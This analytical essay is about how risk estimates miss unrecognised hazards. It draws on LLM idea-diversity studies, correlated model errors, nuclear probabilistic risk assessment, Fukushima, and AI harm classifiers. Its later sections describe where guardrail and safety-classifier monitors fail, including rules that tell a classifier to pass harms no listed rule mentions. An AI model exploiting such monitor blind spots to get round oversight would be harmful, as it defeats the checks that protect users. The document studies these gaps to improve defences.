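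Unsolved medical cases are a closer comparison, because nobody can give the model a list that is sure to contain the answer. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) tested a system called CaBot on 72 rare-disease cases that had puzzled doctors. CaBot's list of possible diagnoses included the specific disease or gene in 46 of them. It named the diagnosis in eight of a subset of 26 cases where the referral letter didn't mention it. For some of the 72 cases, the reference answer was only the specialists' leading suggestion. These results show that a model can propose a cause that doctors had missed, but often doesn't.

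### Methods that increase variety

The simplest method is to ask for more alternatives. When Kirsten and colleagues asked for several names at once, requested alternatives in follow-up questions, or excluded names already given, every model produced more valid names in ten responses than with ordinary sampling. But when they kept excluding earlier answers, 22% of the rounds added nothing new. Making the sampling more random without changing the prompt helped little.

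A model can name nearly all the possible answers when they form a short, familiar list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models to list as many answers as they could. For questions such as naming countries in North America, the best model covered 97% of the correct answers. A standard list of pump faults may be similarly easy to recover.

Each set of 50 answers to an open-ended question received a score for quality and variety, relative to an ideal set. The best single model scored 23.8%, while a program trained to choose the most suitable model for each question scored 26.3%, so using several models can help. Choosing the best model for every question would have scored 33.0%, which is still far from the ideal set.

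Other methods change the order of the search. Under the usual procedure, none of the seven models in the HypoSpace study found any of the valid logical formulas with more than three operators. When Chen and colleagues asked separately for formulas of each length, Grok 4 found 17.2% of these longer formulas, three other models found 3.4% each, and the remaining three still found none. The share of all valid formulas found rose for four models, but DeepSeek-R1's fell from 25.6% to 6.4%. Chen and colleagues also set the number of proposals for each length according to how many valid formulas had that length, which a real harm estimator wouldn't know.

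More varied proposals don't necessarily include more correct ones. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) used hypotheses from a language model to search for the categories that matched a piece of evidence. Searching with one hypothesis found 62.9% of the correct categories, and searching with four ordinary samples found 73.5%. Prompts that forced the four hypotheses to differ found only 66.4% and 68.2%, because the individual hypotheses were worse.

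The measured gain may also depend on what the researchers count. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reworded requests for metaphors and measured large increases in variety by comparing the texts numerically. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers also fell from 48% to about 34%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

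In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), giving a model different personas and asking it to reason step by step produced the most varied ideas of any model condition. These ideas were more varied than people's by one measure, but less varied by another. With ordinary prompts, GPT-4o's pool of 990 ideas had 47.8% unique concepts, compared with 98.8% for people. Developers can also adjust a model's weights. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), doing this to six models reduced the share of their ten most-used words in a word-naming task by about ten percentage points, from 25.5%. Using such methods to estimate harm would still require evidence that they uncover relevant dangers as well as unusual ideas.

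### Do different models miss the same things?

Several models together are most useful if they make different mistakes. If the errors of N estimates all have the same variance, and each pair has correlation r, the average of the estimates is as reliable as

N / (1 + (N − 1) · r)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between small models that made rough estimates of quantities. Thirty estimates were therefore worth only about 1.65 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and older Claude and Gemini models had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, so the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

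The overlap varies between tasks. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on calculations and reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between their patterns of success and failure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer, whereas the study of small models found no clear effect of model family. Some of the overlap in multiple-choice tests may come from the format. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) traced the largest pattern shared among 24 models, apart from general skill, to a preference for certain answer letters. That pattern depended mainly on one small model.

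How a system combines models makes a large difference to its accuracy. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A harm estimator should therefore collect hypotheses from all its models and score each one on the data, instead of discarding those that only one model suggests. This works only if the scorer can recognise a good hypothesis, and a hypothesis that only one model suggests may be a false alarm.

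Different models also often produce the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models gave very similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer and colleagues criticise its measure of similarity, because it also counted 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas as similar. They nevertheless found that 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models compared time to a river. People often use this metaphor too, and neither study reliably compares the models with people. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), Claude and Gemini separately chose concepts to combine into new research directions. Both chose the same concept most often, Claude in 43% of its samples and Gemini in 26%.

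Direct evidence about shared omissions in hazard assessment is limited. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* found that hazard analyses by models from five vendors differed more than threefold in thoroughness, so a second model may add hazards that the first one left out. But *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) found an omission shared by five models from different developers. The models were almost perfect at recognising when a single sensor exceeded its limit, but none gave a precautionary warning when several sensors were high at once and each stayed below its own limit. A guardrail that used all five would therefore have given no warning in those scenarios. The test was small, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are old.

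## The record of risk estimates that left something out

Since the 1970s, engineers have assessed the risks of nuclear plants using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they list what could go wrong and estimate how likely it is. They use event trees to trace what may follow an initial problem, such as a loss of power, and fault trees to break each failure down into combinations of smaller ones. Analysts can include almost any hazard they can describe, so their record shows whether people actually consider the hazards they can describe.

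Suppose a reactor loses its cooling if both of its pumps fail or if the power fails. Each pump has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the power has a 0.01% chance. A fault tree puts the yearly risk at 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0001, or about 0.02%. If there is also a 0.1% chance of a flood that would stop both pumps, the real risk is about 0.12%, six times as high. An analyst can add the flood to the tree in one line, but only after thinking of it.

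### Completeness uncertainty

Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call this problem completeness uncertainty in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They separate it from uncertainty about the numbers in a model and about which of several models to use. Some gaps are known, such as when a plant has no earthquake model or its analysts have left out accidents that happen while the reactor is shut down. Other gaps exist because nobody has recognised the hazard.

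For a known gap, the plant's operator can extend the model or carry out a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst credible outcome and checks that even this would hardly change the total risk. The NRC's staff may reject an application that leaves a gap without good reason. But nobody can do a bounding analysis of hazards they haven't recognised, so for those Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, such as safety margins.

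The review staff generally don't audit the risk model when the calculated risk is at least about ten times below the limit. Leaving out a hazard lowers the calculated risk, so it can also reduce the scrutiny that might have exposed the omission. The staff separately check whether the model covers enough kinds of hazard, but they can only check for kinds they know about.

Analysts have often added hazards to their models only after an accident or another study drew attention to them. According to the NRC's question-and-answer report on risk assessment, a major American study of 1975 gave only a cursory analysis of that year's fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Analysts developed detailed fire models as they learned from the accident. They modeled accidents during shutdown after a French study found that the risk could be comparable to that at full power. Analysts could already describe fires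 and shutdowns, so a richer language would not have helped.

### How to count accidents

One can look for omissions by comparing calculated accident rates with observed ones. The usual measure is the frequency of core damage, meaning fuel damage severe enough to threaten public health if the radioactive material escaped. For 61 American reactors, the NRC found recent calculated values between 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), averaging about 5 × 10⁻⁵. It also collected estimates that Cochran, Gallucci, Kaiser, and Lelieveld and colleagues based on actual accidents.

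| Estimate | Accidents counted | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | 11 in all power reactors, including early ones | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Cochran, 2011 | Three at Fukushima, compared only with reactors that have similar containment | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Cochran, 2012 | Six: Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Gallucci, 2012 | Six, plus estimates of how close other incidents came | 10⁻⁴ for inland US sites, 3 × 10⁻⁴ for coastal sites worldwide |
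| Kaiser, 2012 | Three, with Fukushima as one | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2012 | Four: Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The probability of the observed record depends heavily on how accidents are counted. At a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents in the 15,400 reactor-years that Cochran used in 2012 is 0.77. If accidents were independent, the chance of six or more would be about 0.015%. But a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. Counting them as one leaves four accidents, and the chance of at least that many is about 0.8%. Excluding Fermi 1 as well raises the chance to about 4%.

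Even the definition of a nuclear accident is disputed. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) notes that there is no authoritative public record of accidents, and that its results depend on a fuzzy definition. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* ranks accidents by cost instead of the official severity scale, and counts more than three times as many accidents as studies that use only that scale.

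The NRC objects to all these comparisons because they treat reactors as interchangeable, although designs, sites and regulations differ and operators have improved their plants after past accidents. This is a fair objection to using a worldwide average for one American plant. The United States has had one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. The calculated average rate implies a 17% chance of at least one accident over that period, so the American record doesn't contradict the calculations. The NRC accepts that a large gap between calculated and historical estimates should prompt analysts to re-examine their models. It also says that analysts typically don't quantify completeness uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the model omits, so the published error ranges mostly describe uncertainty about the hazards already in the model.

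### The tsunami at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the coast of Japan sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut its power. According to Japan Press Weekly (2011), the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared it for a wave of 5.7 metres, but the tsunami was 13.1 metres high. In 2008, TEPCO had calculated that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima could send waves of 8.4 to 15.7 metres towards its plants there. It gave this estimate to the regulator four days before the disaster.

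TEPCO had therefore described the scenario that proved decisive. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a company spokesman said that the analysis assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". The analysts had based it on an 1896 earthquake because no such tsunami had happened off Fukushima. A TEPCO official quoted in *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), a repost of a press report, called the analysis an extreme simulation that required no changes to the plant. A second assessment had put the wave at 8.7 to 9.2 metres at the water intake, but TEPCO expected that wave to stay off the main site.

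Greenpeace International's *Lessons from Fukushima*, a campaign document, cites an earlier TEPCO study that put the probability of a tsunami of at least six metres at 10% over 50 years, or about 0.2% a year. Even if only one such wave in twenty damaged a reactor, the yearly risk from tsunamis alone would be about 10⁻⁴, equal to the highest of the recent American estimates for all causes combined.

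TEPCO had the hypothesis of a large wave but gave it too little weight, so a larger hypothesis space or a better search would not have corrected this error. A bounding analysis might have failed too. Drouin and colleagues define a credible outcome as one that relevant experts can believe and that has a sound technical basis, and TEPCO argued in its defence that the large wave had no such basis. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) concludes that the accident was preventable, and that TEPCO and the regulator might have foreseen a massive tsunami if they had followed international best practice.

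Hindsight makes these omissions look easier to avoid than they were, because people remember the dismissed warnings that came true and forget those that didn't. Greenpeace International quotes a TEPCO representative's reply to earlier concerns: "if we engineered factoring in every possible worst case scenario, nothing would get built". A guardrail that acted on every theory in its plausible set would have the same problem.

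### When the argument may be flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why a very small risk estimate is hard to take at face value. An analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose a model gives an action a 10⁻⁹ probability of causing a disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model omits a mechanism that would raise this probability to 1%. The possible omission adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵, to the total risk, which is about ten thousand times the model's estimate. A more detailed calculation that lowered that estimate to 10⁻¹² would leave the total practically unchanged.

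Some real estimates fall in this range. Herbert Kouts, a US reactor safety official, told the press in 1974 that the odds of a major catastrophe at a given reactor were between one in a billion and one in ten billion a year (quoted by Devanney in a blog post). WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* reports that the manufacturer Areva more recently estimated that its newest design would suffer core damage once in 1.6 million reactor-years. If Areva's analysis had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of omitting a mechanism that damages the core in 1% of years, the real figure would be about 17 times as high. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records a physicist's spoken estimate of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. When an estimate is that low, the only part of the risk worth discussing is the chance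 that the argument contains a mistake.

An error rate of one in a thousand may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospitals make dosing errors in about 1–2% of drug administrations. These figures indicate how often careful people make mistakes, but they don't measure how often a risk model omits an important mechanism.

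Ord and colleagues also divide the probability that an argument is sound into three factors:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) · P(model adequate | theory adequate) · P(calculation correct)

In these terms, a hypothesis missing from the space can make the theory or the model inadequate, while one that is in the space but missed by the search counts as an error in the calculation. If a universal hypothesis space made the first two factors equal to 1, but the search found the relevant theory only nine times in ten, P(A) would be 0.9.

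Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, uncertainty about an argument could just as well lower the estimated risk as raise it, but when an estimate is already close to zero, nearly any alternative is higher. They also say that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, even though every argument may be flawed. If two arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both would be flawed one time in a million, and the extra risk in the example would fall from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸. But if half of the flaws were mechanisms that both analysts had overlooked, it would fall only to about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

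### AI classifiers and unfamiliar harms

AI companies already use harm classifiers, which label requests, responses or records of an agent's actions as harmful or harmless. Many learn from examples sorted into a fixed list of categories. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested the effect of a missing category by removing all examples of four randomly chosen topics from the training data. On three of the four, the classifier did about as well as one trained on every topic, apparently because it had learned features that many harmful requests share. However, the missing topics were still familiar kinds of harm, and the underlying language model's earlier training data may have covered them.

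*Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guardrail models across eight domains and found that each was strong in some and weak in others. One commercial product, Bedrock Guardrail, caught between 27% and 80% of the harmful cases, depending on the part of the benchmark. Newer versions of a model tended to handle a wider range of risks, but weren't always better at the common ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which generates training examples from a detailed list of harms, acknowledges that its coverage is "bounded by taxonomy resolution".

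Some newer classifiers read a written policy each time they are used, so a developer can add a kind of harm by describing it in the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when there are too few examples to train a classifier for each risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes that it takes more computation and time than an ordinary classifier. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) comes with 28 categories and lets its operators define new ones without retraining. Adding a category this way resembles the inspector's suggestion of a cracked casing.

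Applying a new policy correctly is a separate skill. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tests it with almost 60,000 pairs of a policy and a record of an agent's actions, each labelled as a violation or not. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policies from that benchmark's training set to its model's training data raised the model's score on the benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26, but barely improved its scores on two others. The paper concludes that training on policies doesn't by itself solve the wider problem of generalisation.

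Researchers have started to design stricter tests. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), earlier tests of image classifiers used one fixed policy, so they could not show how well a classifier performs when the definition of harm changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) includes policy definitions that were absent from training, and judges the same image under two policies that require opposite answers. A classifier gets credit only if both answers are right, so the test exposes any classifier that ignores the policy and applies the definition of harm it learned in training.

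All of these policy tests give the classifier the rule it needs, so they don't measure whether it would notice a danger that no rule mentions. Some classifiers are told not to flag such dangers. *SafePyramid* (2026) reproduces the official prompt for DynaGuard-8B, which tells the model to answer PASS if the agent has broken none of the numbered rules. A model following that instruction would pass a harm missing from the list even if it recognised the harm. *ConsisGuard* (2026) acknowledges that its own written rules may be incomplete and that this can cause failures.

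### Reserving probability for the unknown

A harm estimator could add a fixed amount to every estimate, such as the 10⁻⁵ in the earlier calculation, to allow for what its model omits. The same amount would be added whether the true theory was absent, the search missed it, or the scorer dismissed it, as TEPCO did. But the designer has to choose the amount without evidence about the missing mechanism, which is also the difficulty with Shimony's catch-all hypothesis. If the omitted mechanism caused harm half the time instead of 1% of the time, the amount would have to be 5 × 10⁻⁴.

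A fixed reserve also can't distinguish a dangerous action from a safe one. A reserve of 10⁻⁵ blocks every action if the threshold is 10⁻⁶, and if the threshold is 10⁻³, it changes a decision only when the original estimate was already within 1% of the threshold. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the related objection that if tiny probabilities of enormous harm matter, they might prohibit almost anything. It answers that this isn't relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That may be right about the development of AI as a whole, but a guardrail that judges thousands of ordinary actions would still face the objection.

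A designer could reserve more for unfamiliar actions and less for routine ones. The system could also reduce the reserve as it gains experience. In the example, 500 safe repetitions of an action would lower the probability of the omitted mechanism from one in a thousand to about seven in a million, if the mechanism were equally likely to cause harm each time. But the system has to judge which actions are alike, and it may not be able to tell a cracked pump from a sound one.

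### Abstention and outside review

A system can decline to give a number and pass the decision to a person. The NRC's staff do something similar when they reject an application because its risk model has an unjustified gap. A policy-reading classifier could have a third answer for cases that seem harmful but break no rule. Abstaining can work whether the hypothesis space lacks the true theory or the system merely missed it, but the system needs some sign of trouble, such as data that no current hypothesis explains. Abstaining would not have helped with the cracked casing when the gauge readings were normal, or at Fukushima, where TEPCO thought it understood the risk.

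The more often the system abstains, the more work it leaves for people. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the system refers 2% of them for a 15-minute human review, the reviews will take 50 person-hours a day. Waiting can also be dangerous. A pump that stops while an operator decides what to do may leave a reactor without cooling, so the system needs a safe way to wait.

Outside reviewers can help when the failure is one of search, by adding a scenario that the original analysts could have stated but didn't, as the French study did with accidents during shutdown. Adding one takes fairly little work when the harm estimator's hypothesis space can already express it. But reviewers need time, access to the system and enough independence to think of different dangers, and each false alarm they add takes more work to rule out.

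When analysts have already considered a scenario and dismissed it, suggesting it again achieves little. Reviewers then need the authority to challenge its probability, or to demand protection while the probability is in dispute. At a coastal plant, protection could mean putting backup generators on higher ground. That costs money even if no large wave ever comes, but it protects the generators against any flood that stays below them, including one from a cause nobody listed.
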